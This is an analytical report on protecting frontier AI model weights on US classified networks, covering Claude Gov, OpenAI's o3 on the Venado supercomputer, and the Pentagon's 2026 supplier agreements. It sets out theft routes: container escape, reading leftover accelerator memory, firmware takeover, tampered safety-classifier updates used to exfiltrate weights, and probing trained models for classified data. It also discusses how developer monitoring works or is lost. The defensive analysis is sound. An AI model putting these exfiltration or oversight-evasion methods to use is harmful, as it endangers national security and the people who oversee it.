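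By August, the government had largely abandoned that argument in the parallel case in California. Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access, and that the government now conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government and its contractors ran the machines, and they had good reason to produce evidence of a hidden connection if one existed. They produced none, which makes Anthropic's account fairly convincing.

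The District Court also treated as undisputed how a new version goes into service. Anthropic provides the model, then cloud providers and the Department test its security and evaluate its answers. During this testing, Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. The Department then approves the model for operations. Once in service, the model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.

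Claude Gov also has less monitoring than the commercial version. The commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The restrictions on use are terms in a contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

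In September, however, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation that Hegseth had made under a separate law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". That fear mainly concerns what Anthropic might train into a model before delivery, so it is compatible with the finding that the company cannot reach a model afterwards. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

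Anthropic's lack of access both helps and hurts weight security. A remote kill switch would need some connection to the classified network, and an attacker who broke into Anthropic could try to use that connection. Without one, a break-in at Anthropic does not lead directly to the government's copy. But Anthropic also cannot see an intruder copying the weights or fix the weakness that let the intruder in. The host has to do both, and it also has to protect each new version while people deliver, test and install it.

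### What Anthropic has promised about copies held by others

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of its models, took effect in May 2025. It included a security standard called ASL-3 for the company's more capable models. If a partner company held a copy of such a model in an environment with different safeguards, Anthropic had to document how the model would still meet the standard. The policy did not commit Anthropic to getting the weights back or confirming their deletion at the end of a contract.

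ASL-3 was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new attack techniques or by recruiting an insider. Version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders, broadly people who have, or can get, lasting access to systems that process the weights. The previous version had counted Anthropic's employees among the attackers to stop, except for insiders working for a state.

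These exclusions leave out the most important potential attackers on a classified network. The most likely outside attacker is a foreign intelligence service, and the host's administrators are insiders with the kind of access the policy describes. Anthropic could therefore fully meet ASL-3 without showing that a Claude Gov site could withstand either. The earliest Claude Gov models may have lacked even ASL-3 protection, because Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, two months after the Defense Department began using them. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so its exclusions may no longer apply.

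### Removing the copies

On 5 March 2026, the Defense Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures three weeks later, but her injunction left the Department free to change suppliers. In June, Michael said the Department had finished about two-thirds of the transition. MeriTalk reported a 29 September deadline for the Department and its contractors to remove all Anthropic software. By 11 September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

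The Department announced in October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defence official, said that Claude would have been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven.

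Stopping use and deleting the weights are separate steps, and the public evidence is much better for the first than for the second.

| Step | Public evidence for the Defense Department |
|---|---|
| Staff stop using Claude | The Department confirmed this in October 2026 |
| Engineers disconnect Claude from other software | The Department described this as about two-thirds complete in June 2026, and the October statement implies that it finished |
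| Hosts shut down the running copies | The October statement does not mention this |
| Hosts delete stored weights, old versions and backups | The March order to remove "products" could cover this, but the October statement mentions only use |

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* quotes the same one-sentence statement, which could be true even if the weights were still on a disk. The court's summary of the March order describes removing products from systems, networks and procurement lists, but describes no procedure for destroying model files or proving to Anthropic that they are gone.

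Some copies may also have stayed in service legitimately. The appeals court's ruling did not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, so intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department could keep using Claude. If those agencies and the Department shared a copy in one of Amazon's classified regions, Amazon would have had to keep the weights there after the Department left.

Anthropic could not check a deletion, because it has no access to the systems. Someone with access could confirm that the weights were missing from the places they searched, but not that nobody had copied them earlier. The most useful evidence would be records that the host kept while the model was in service. The host could list every copy and backup, identify each by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and record who deleted it and when. An outside auditor with the right clearance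 could then compare the list with the system's logs.

Encryption could make this easier. If a host stores the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the keys makes any forgotten backups unreadable. This works only if nobody saved an unencrypted copy while the model was running. Confidential computing would reduce that risk, but it is not public whether Claude Gov's hosts used it.

Sending the weights back to Anthropic would achieve little, because the company presumably has its own copy and sending a file does not erase it from the site. Agencies also normally keep or destroy storage devices that have held classified data, so deleting the weights on site is more realistic than returning them.

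### Retention and compulsion by the government

The dispute also raised the possibility that a government might keep a model, or demand access to one, against the developer's wishes. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth warned that if Anthropic did not accept his terms, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, but also ordered Anthropic to continue its services to the Department for up to six months. Anthropic had already offered to keep its models available for as long as the Department needed them while it moved to another provider.

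The government hardly needed the Act for the copies already installed. It or its contractors had the weights, Anthropic could not switch the copies off, and only a contract limited their use. The Act would have mattered more for future models, or if the Department had wanted Anthropic to retrain an existing one.

An organisation that keeps a copy of the weights after its contract ends could violate the developer's rights and use the model in ways the developer had refused. But no outsider would have gained the weights, so counting this as theft would exaggerate the chance that a hostile state or a criminal group obtains the model.

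Keeping an unused copy can still make such a theft more likely. The copy needs protection for as long as it exists, but the people responsible for it have less reason to pay for that protection or even to remember where it is. It could become the kind of neglected extra copy that RAND warned about. Officials could also create new copies by passing the weights to another contractor. The weights would lose value as better models appeared, so the danger would be greatest soon after an agency stopped using them and staff moved on to the replacement.

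## OpenAI's reasoning model on the Los Alamos supercomputer

The weights for ChatGPT Gov and Claude Gov are stored in cloud companies' data centres. OpenAI has also installed a model on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory designed the first atomic bomb and still works on the US nuclear arsenal. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the Department of Energy, and is managed by a contractor, Triad National Security.

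Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the agreement on 30 January 2025, along with plans to install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, and to move Venado to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model". On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main nuclear weapons laboratories, share the machine, so one installation can serve all three.

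### Delivery by briefcase

OpenAI first had to package the weights with the software that runs them, so that the model could work outside the company's own service. Little about this step is public. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment but did not say what Microsoft would do. To steal the weights at this stage, an attacker would need access to the computer where staff assembled the package, or help from one of those staff. The package would be more useful to an attacker than the weights alone, because it would also include the model's architecture and a working program to run it.

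The main public account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 story based on a visit to the laboratory. According to Vox, the o3 weights arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by an OpenAI representative and armed security. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before.

Hand delivery works well for a file of this size, since a few drives can hold several terabytes. It also means OpenAI and the laboratory don't need a network connection that an attacker might later use. A thief would have to learn the date and route, then rob the couriers or copy the drives unnoticed. OpenAI would at least know about a robbery immediately, whereas it might never notice a careful network intrusion. A robber would get nothing usable if OpenAI encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, but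 Vox did not say whether it did.

At the laboratory, somebody copied the weights from the drives to Venado's storage. The public accounts do not cover who did this, whether they checked the files for tampering, or what happened to the drives afterwards. A drive left in a cupboard would be another neglected copy, and a thief could steal it with only the help of an insider who had access to the room.

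Venado at first served a wide range of scientific research and moved to the secure network only in August, according to Vox. The laboratory's announcement dated the move to "earlier this year", which could mean August or before. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a newsletter item from 11 June, still described the installation as a plan, but it repeated text from January, so it doesn't establish whether the installation came before the move.

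If Vox is right and staff loaded the weights on arrival, OpenAI's newest reasoning model spent up to three months on a machine outside the classified network. Vox also reported that Venado's move to that network cut off several research projects, so some people who had used the machine before the move lost access. A thief could have started with one of their accounts. The laboratory may have kept the model well away from other users, and no report suggests that anyone tried to steal it, but the copy was probably at greater risk during those months than at any other time.

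### A machine with many users

Unlike a machine that only serves a model, a research supercomputer runs programs that its users write. Researchers log in and submit their programs as jobs. A scheduler program decides which jobs run on which chips, and when. The jobs read and write files on shared storage, within permissions that administrators set.

Venado has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 with processors only. A one-terabyte model would fit in the fast memory of about a dozen accelerators, assuming each has 96 gigabytes. Los Alamos National Laboratory has not published how many chips run o3, but most of the machine is probably free for other work. The laboratory has described one team that used Venado to predict when materials will fail. Since the network move, the machine has also run simulations of how nuclear weapons would behave under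 stress.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), compares AI data centres with research supercomputers. The table draws on that draft but simplifies it, since many AI data centres also rent out their chips.

| | Research supercomputer | Machine that only serves a model |
|---|---|---|
| What users can do | Log in, run their own programs, transfer files | Send requests through a gateway and receive answers |
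| How work reaches the chips | A scheduler assigns chips to each job for a limited time | The model stays loaded and answers requests as they arrive |
| Storage | Fast file systems that many projects share | Storage for one service |
| Administrators' work | Supporting many unrelated projects and programs | Running one service |

People who only chat with o3 have little chance of getting its weights. According to Vox, they use it from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, so they receive only text. They could collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, an attack called distillation. But they would have to get the answers off a classified network, and anyone could have collected such answers more easily with an ordinary OpenAI account.

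Users who can run their own programs on the machine are a bigger concern. Operators often confine each user's program to a container or virtual machine to isolate it from everything else on the same computer. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker may break out and reach the underlying computer or neighbouring memory. On Venado, an attacker who did this and gained administrator access could search the shared storage for the weights.

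A thief could also try to recover weights left in memory. While the model is running, each accelerator assigned to it holds part of the weights. If staff stop the model on some accelerators and the scheduler gives them to another job before their memory is cleared, the new job may be able to read what is left. Each accelerator would yield only a fragment, so the thief would have to repeat this on many accelerators and work out how the fragments fit together.

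The draft also covers the management controller, a small separate computer on each server's main circuit board. Administrators use it to restart and configure the server even when the operating system is not running. An attacker who takes over the controller can change the firmware, the built-in software that starts the server, and may keep control even after staff replace the disks and reinstall the rest of the software.

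An administrator with full control of Venado may not need any of these techniques, because they can probably read the weights directly. The laboratory has not said whether it uses confidential computing to prevent this. Controlling the software that manages the machines can give similar access. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* reported that the laboratory had moved seven computing clusters, with more than 11,000 computers between them, to one open-source management system. The management system can quickly swap the operating system on part of a cluster, and an attacker who controlled that function could install an operating system designed to copy whatever the computers hold. ExecutiveGov did not list the clusters, so Venado may not be one of them. Several computing centres can find and fix flaws in shared open-source software, but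 a serious flaw could affect all seven clusters at once.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared machines. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants protection from harmful code. At Los Alamos, the users and the operator all belong to the nuclear weapons laboratories, and OpenAI is the outsider. The laboratories have much stronger reasons to protect weapons data than to protect OpenAI's weights. This difference matters little while the data and the weights are on the same network and share its protection, but it matters more when a copy of the weights is on a delivery drive or in an old backup.

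The NIST draft states that AI data centres currently lack established security standards, but it will not determine how Los Alamos should protect the weights, because NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. The draft also leaves out the site's perimeter, buildings, supply chain and staff. A nuclear weapons laboratory is likely to be strongest in several of these areas, so the draft covers more of Venado's probable weaknesses than of its strengths.

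### What the site offers in return

Los Alamos is a fenced site where secrecy is central to the work. Vox described its computers as closed off from the wider internet, and the laboratory would not let the visiting reporter question the model. People who use or maintain a classified system need security clearances, which involve much deeper background checks than a private employer can usually run.

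Isolation creates three problems for a remote attacker. The attacker must first get malicious software into the network, perhaps by hiding it in a program that the laboratory will install. This is possible in principle, and Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack in which someone slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a widely used set of AI tools. The software must then, without outside instructions, gain enough control over Venado to read the weights. Finally, it must get a very large file out of a closed network.

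An insider could solve all three problems. A cleared administrator could copy the weights to a drive and carry it out of the building, much as OpenAI's courier carried them in. The laboratory's defence depends on limiting who can attach a drive, searching people at the exits and recording large copying jobs. Guo and Tomlinson also mention capping outgoing network data at high-security data centres, but a cap would not stop someone from carrying out a drive. Classified sites, including Los Alamos, have had insider breaches before, so clearances reduce this risk but do not remove it.

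Such an insider would also have better targets than the model, because Venado's network gives access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. These files can be far smaller than a model's weights, and a foreign intelligence service could not find them in a commercial data centre. OpenAI was serving o3 to the public from commercial data centres while Los Alamos was using it, so a foreign service could try to steal the model there instead. Unless those data centres were much better guarded than the evidence suggests, the Los Alamos copy added little to the overall chance of theft once it was on the classified network.

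### How the copy loses value

The Los Alamos copy was most valuable when it was new, before OpenAI released later models. In a public talk in December 2025, an OpenAI executive and the head of AI at Livermore discussed GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had followed o3 (OpenAI, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs*, 2025). By August 2026, agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026).

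The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch gave 142.3 for o1, 150 for GPT-5 and, in September 2026, 167 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released o3 between o1 and GPT-5, so its score is probably between theirs, about 17 points or more behind Astra. Within 16 months of its delivery, the Los Alamos copy had therefore fallen roughly as far behind Astra as GPT-4, at 125.8, was behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

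As a stolen model ages, it gives the thief less of an advantage over everyone else, but it does not become less dangerous. If o3 could help someone write malicious software in 2025, it can still do so. A state that stole o3 in May 2025 would have had one of the world's best models. By late 2026, it could probably have done as well by downloading an open-weight model. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Argonne, another Energy Department laboratory, already offers researchers open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI on its own machines.

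OpenAI does not show customers o3's full reasoning, but a thief with the weights could read all of it and use it to train another model. The software in the package might also reveal how OpenAI runs its models efficiently. Rival developers have since published their own reasoning models and efficient software, so these secrets have lost value too, though perhaps more slowly than the model itself.

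The copy's value would rise again if the laboratories trained o3 further on classified data. Nuclear test records from the decades before 1992 exist nowhere else, and a model trained on them might reveal some of their contents. The theft of such a model would be above all a leak of nuclear secrets. The laboratories want models trained on this kind of data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* quotes the leader of a joint project as saying that commercial and open models are of limited use for some NNSA work because their developers cannot access NNSA data. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia therefore trained a prototype together. Each kept its own data and sent only updated weights to the other two, under a written agreement on weight transfers. Public accounts of that project do not mention o3, and OpenAI has not announced a version of o3 trained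 on weapons data.

### Replacement and disposal

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have announced a newer model on Venado, and Vox still described the installed model as o3 in April 2026. The laboratory might not publicise an upgrade on a classified machine, so o3 may no longer be the only model there. But the public record suggests that the copy of o3 has stayed on Venado while OpenAI has replaced the model several times elsewhere.

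Kelley's report shows that a hosted service is much easier to update. OpenAI can make GPT-5.6 available to every agency on ChatGPT Enterprise without delivering weights to any of them. To update Venado by the method Vox described, the company and the laboratory would have to repeat the whole delivery, and each step would give an attacker another chance to steal the weights of a current model.

The weights may stay on Venado until the laboratory retires the machine. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, according to Vox. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024) dates the machine's opening to April 2024, so its retirement could come between 2027 and 2029. Working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but disks do not, so staff would have to find and destroy every disk or tape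 that held the weights, including any backups and the original delivery drives. To exploit a mistake, an attacker would need a readable disk that escaped destruction, or help from someone who handled the disposal. No plan for removing OpenAI's weights is public. The laboratory's normal procedures for classified disks should cover those in Venado, and o3 would be at least two years old by then. The danger would be greater if the laboratory installed a much newer model shortly before retiring the machine.

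Los Alamos is due to get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build them with NVIDIA chips. Vox had expected both to start work in the summer of 2026, one on weapons research and the other on less sensitive science. ExecutiveGov now reports that Mission will be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028, so Venado may have to stay in service longer than the laboratory intended.

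Each of the new machines will run conventional simulations on the same infrastructure as AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Guo and Tomlinson count such agents among the possible insiders because they act autonomously inside the system. If OpenAI or another developer installs closed weights on these machines, the laboratory will have to protect the weights from other users' programs and from agents with legitimate access.

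## The Pentagon's 2026 push to put frontier models on every classified network

OpenAI's model at Los Alamos and Anthropic's on Amazon's classified cloud began as separate projects. During 2026 the Defense Department made such installations standing policy. It now plans to run several companies' models at every classification level and to replace them with new versions soon after release, which would give thieves more and newer government copies to target.

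### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent an AI strategy to senior Pentagon leaders, military commanders and agency directors (Department of War, 2026). He told the AI office of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that would put the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made meeting this 30-day limit "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He also wanted leading models to reach three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels" through GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal.

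The 30-day deadline would make government copies more attractive to steal by keeping them up to date. The Los Alamos copy lost much of its value as OpenAI released better models, and the models in government clouds have tended to lag behind the best on sale. A site that met the deadline would always hold a model close to the best on sale. A thief could still look for the same model in the developer's commercial data centres, where it would already be running, because the 30 days begin only at public release.

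Faster delivery also leaves less time for security checks. Before a system goes onto a Defense Department network, an official normally grants an Authorization to Operate, a formal decision that its risks are acceptable. Hegseth listed these authorisations among the "blockers" to eliminate and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Many security controls come from policy rather than statute, so the board could in principle waive some that protect model weights.

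Hegseth also called for rapid reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's authorisation instead of repeating the tests. This saves time with little loss if the systems are identical, but any flaw the first office missed spreads to every site that relied on its approval. The Department is also instructed to work with other agencies to develop technical standards for new secure data centres, which could improve security.

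The Department has moved more slowly than the memorandum demands, even on unclassified networks. OpenAI signed an agreement for GenAI.mil in February, but ChatGPT joined the portal only on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that xAI's Grok arrived the same day. Approving a new supplier probably takes longer than updating an existing supplier's models, but updates have been slow too. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reported that the portal was getting Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash on 27 April. Google had released the Flash model more than four months earlier, in December.

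The deadline is therefore better read as a goal than as a description of what happens. The office responsible for it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and its existing programmes continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

### From one main supplier to eight companies

In February, Under Secretary Emil Michael told technology executives at a White House meeting that the military wanted their models at all classification levels. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays a Reuters report, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the companies under pressure. The Department's dispute with Anthropic then made it urgent to find other suppliers. But Vincent reported that Michael told reporters in September that relying on one company's model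 had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The Department therefore seems likely to keep several suppliers' models installed at once, whatever happens in court.

xAI reached its agreement on 23 February, according to a July letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Warren (2026)). OpenAI followed on 27 February, and Google signed on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including these three. By then xAI was part of SpaceX.

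| Company | Classified agreement | What it supplies | Publicly known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | 23 February 2026 | Grok models | In use in the Maven Smart System by September |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | The models behind ChatGPT | In use in the Maven Smart System by September |
| Google | 27 April 2026 | Gemini models | Start date on classified networks undisclosed |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Announced 1 May 2026 | Cloud infrastructure | Both already ran classified clouds; new installations undisclosed |
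| Oracle | Announced 1 May 2026 | Probably cloud infrastructure | Undisclosed |
| NVIDIA | Announced 1 May 2026 | Probably open-weight models and computing technology | Undisclosed |
| Reflection | Announced 1 May 2026 | Probably open-weight models | Had released no model by early July |

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers two environments, Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7). IL6 is for data up to Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon's main Secret network is SIPRNet, and its Top Secret network is JWICS. The Department has not published a list of which models run on which networks.

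The eight companies do not necessarily add eight new sets of weights to steal. Michael described them as a mix of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. An infrastructure company may host another company's model without adding one of its own, and nobody needs to steal an open-weight model. The main closed models on the list come from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

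Google's deal gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. API access normally leaves the weights with Google, but The Next Web reported that the deal covers air-gapped classified networks, so a copy of Gemini has to run inside them. The Next Web also reported that Google is not developing custom models under the deal, so the weights are probably the same as those of a commercial version.

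Much about the agreements remains secret. Breaking Defense reported that on 1 May some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling details, and that the Department gave no prices or dates for the models' arrival. Warren complained that the Department had told Congress little except that the contracts allow "lawful operational use". Her ten questions to Hegseth covered the choice of suppliers, surveillance, autonomous weapons and testing, but not theft of the models.

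The most complete contract documents come from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 heavily redacted pages, including one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. Public accounts leave out how many sites hold each model, who administers the machines, how new versions arrive, and what happens to the weights when a contract ends.

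An unreleased model would be more valuable to a thief than anything on the May list. Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos before its public release. The reports did not establish where the model ran. If the NSA had its own copy, that copy would have been of a model not yet available through any public service, although Anthropic would also have had the weights.

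### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI has disclosed more about its classified deployment than the other suppliers have. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes four terms that affect where its models run and who can access them.

- The Department gets the models only through a cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on edge devices.
- OpenAI runs and updates the "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, and decides what goes into it.
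- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
- The Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, cannot use the service without a new agreement.

An edge device is a computer near where people or machines use its results, such as in a drone, vehicle, ship or field headquarters. OpenAI excluded these devices because it does not want its models to control autonomous weapons. It argued that a cloud-only deployment could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because a weapon that has to keep working after losing its radio link needs a model on board. OpenAI did not mention weight theft as a reason.

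The restriction still limits the number of copies. A cloud region can serve thousands of users from machines in a few buildings, whereas each disconnected device needs its own copy of the weights. The devices would also be harder to guard than a data centre because they travel, many people maintain them, and an enemy may capture one intact. A captor could take as long as it liked to dismantle the machine and would not need to get a large file past a network monitor.

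Today's largest models need more hardware than a small drone could carry, which weakens this benefit somewhat. A developer would put a smaller model with less valuable weights on the drone. The restriction matters more for ships, command posts and transportable server racks, which could run a large model. OpenAI's published terms do not define "edge", so it is unclear whether they would exclude a rack of cloud servers on a ship.

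Hegseth's memorandum, by contrast, calls for more computing power "from datacenters to the edge" and rapid model updates "across all echelons", meaning every level of command. The other suppliers' terms on edge devices are not public. If one of them allowed its models to be installed on such devices, those models could be on far more machines than OpenAI's. The Department could also use open-weight models at the edge. Losing a device would then not expose a developer's secrets unless someone had trained the model further on private data.

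The terms may also affect what is in the weights. OpenAI said it was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document from the lawsuit described a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Reducing refusals might have required OpenAI to train a government variant, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

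Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Adjusting these settings may not change the weights, since the developer can loosen a filter that runs alongside the model. In that case, a thief who took only the weights would get the same file as before the adjustment.

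### A channel for updates, and a path for attackers

OpenAI said the deployment's design would let it "independently verify" that the Department respected the company's limits, partly by running and updating classifiers. A classifier here is a program, often a small model, that flags requests or answers that break a rule. OpenAI has to get new versions into the classified cloud to update the classifiers, and someone at OpenAI has to see what they flag to verify that the limits are respected.

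OpenAI has not explained how this works on a network closed to the internet. The main possibilities differ in how much control the developer keeps and what an attacker could exploit.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What an attacker could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Live connection to the developer | Watch use as it happens and change or stop the service quickly | A break-in at the developer could spread to the classified site, and stolen data could leave by the same connection |
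| Files go in by controlled transfer, and cleared company staff work inside | Update in batches and review flagged requests on site | A tampered update, or a dishonest or deceived employee |
| Full isolation after delivery | Nothing, until the customer accepts a new version | Delivery of the next version, and insiders at the site |

OpenAI's emphasis on cleared staff fits the arrangement in which people work inside the network, but it doesn't rule out a connection.

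If the classified site had a live connection to OpenAI for oversight, an attacker could break into the system where OpenAI prepares updates and hide malicious code in a new classifier. The site would accept the update because it came from OpenAI with a valid signature. If the classifier ran on the same machines as the model, or could get control of them, the code could read the weights and send them out disguised as monitoring data.

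Engineers can make each of these steps harder. They can run the classifiers on separate machines that never hold the weights, and inspect each update before transferring it. They can also severely limit outgoing data, because monitoring sends far less of it than weight theft would. Under the cap in RAND's example, the site could still send 400 one-kilobyte reports each hour, but a thief would need centuries to copy out a large model's weights. The Department also has its own reason to limit this channel, because the reports might contain classified text from users' requests.

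Removing the connection altogether removes the danger, but the developer can then no longer see misuse or quickly fix a flaw in the software that runs the model. Claude Gov worked roughly this way, with a monitor whose scores Anthropic could not see. Employees who signed an open letter against Google's deal similarly argued that Google could not monitor or limit the use of its tools on air-gapped networks. Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon's New AI Deal with Google* puts the number of signers at more than 600.

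Losing that kind of monitoring weakens oversight of the customer more than it weakens weight security. A classifier built to flag surveillance requests would not detect an administrator copying the weights to a drive. Detecting that requires monitoring file access and outgoing data, which the host can do without a connection to the developer.

An isolated network also has to accept files from outside, including each new model. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system but differently once on a classified one. Testing before the transfer might miss it. The 30-day deadline would make such transfers more frequent and leave less time to inspect each one.

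Cleared company staff can do some of the work that would otherwise require the connection, since they can install updates and review flagged requests without sending anything out. They also add to the number of insiders. OpenAI's February contract amendment allows its engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, according to The Intercept. An engineer who helps officers use the model there does not need access to its weights, so the risk depends on whether the host gives these staff ordinary accounts or administrator rights. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might explain this, but the government redacted all of it.

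### Training copies on classified data

The models on classified networks can process secret documents that users give them, but this does not change the weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data.

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in data centres accredited for classified projects, where staff would pair a copy of a model with the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. An official said that the Pentagon would first test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

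A model may memorise some passages during training, especially ones that appear many times, and learn facts that it can restate in other words. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes MIT Technology Review's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves". The weights would then contain traces of classified information as well as the model's general abilities.

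A thief could look for those traces by giving the model the opening of a likely document and seeing how it continues. A more careful method is to compare the trained model with the original. Suppose a foreign service wants to know whether the United States has found a hidden tunnel at one of its bases. It writes a sentence that mentions the tunnel and has both models calculate how probable the wording is. If the original gives a key phrase a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 50, the classified data may have mentioned the tunnel. These numbers are invented, and a real test would need many sentences and produce false alarms. But someone with the weights could run millions of such tests unnoticed.

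A thief who stole a model trained on secret documents would not recover all of them, because models memorise only part of their training data and often produce false statements. Engineers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated passages before training. A safer alternative is to keep the documents in a database and let the model retrieve only those that the user may see. Access to secrets in the weights is harder to restrict by user, because every user queries the same weights. Fortune described agencies already struggling to use language models on secret data without exposing the wrong information. Training on that data would make the problem worse.

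A trained model might even need a higher classification than any document it was trained on. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products, described the underlying problem in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He said an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could work out which military units were most vulnerable, even if no single document contained that assessment. He was discussing systems that read documents rather than learn from them, but a model trained on all three sources might make similar inferences wherever someone ran it.

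Los Alamos has less reason to protect OpenAI's weights than its own weapons data. But if an agency trained a model on its own intelligence, it would have a stronger reason to guard the weights, because losing them would be a breach of the agency's secrets. The rules for classified material would presumably apply to every copy of that model, including backups and old versions.

Training a model on classified documents would give an attacker a stronger reason to steal its weights, since the developer's commercial copy would not contain the same information. The added incentive would be smaller at a site that also stores the original documents, which are more accurate and usually take up much less space. It would be greater if officials copied the trained model to other sites, because the secrets would then be in places that had never held the documents. If the developer trained a separate adapter,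 the secrets would be in a much smaller file, which would be easier to smuggle out.

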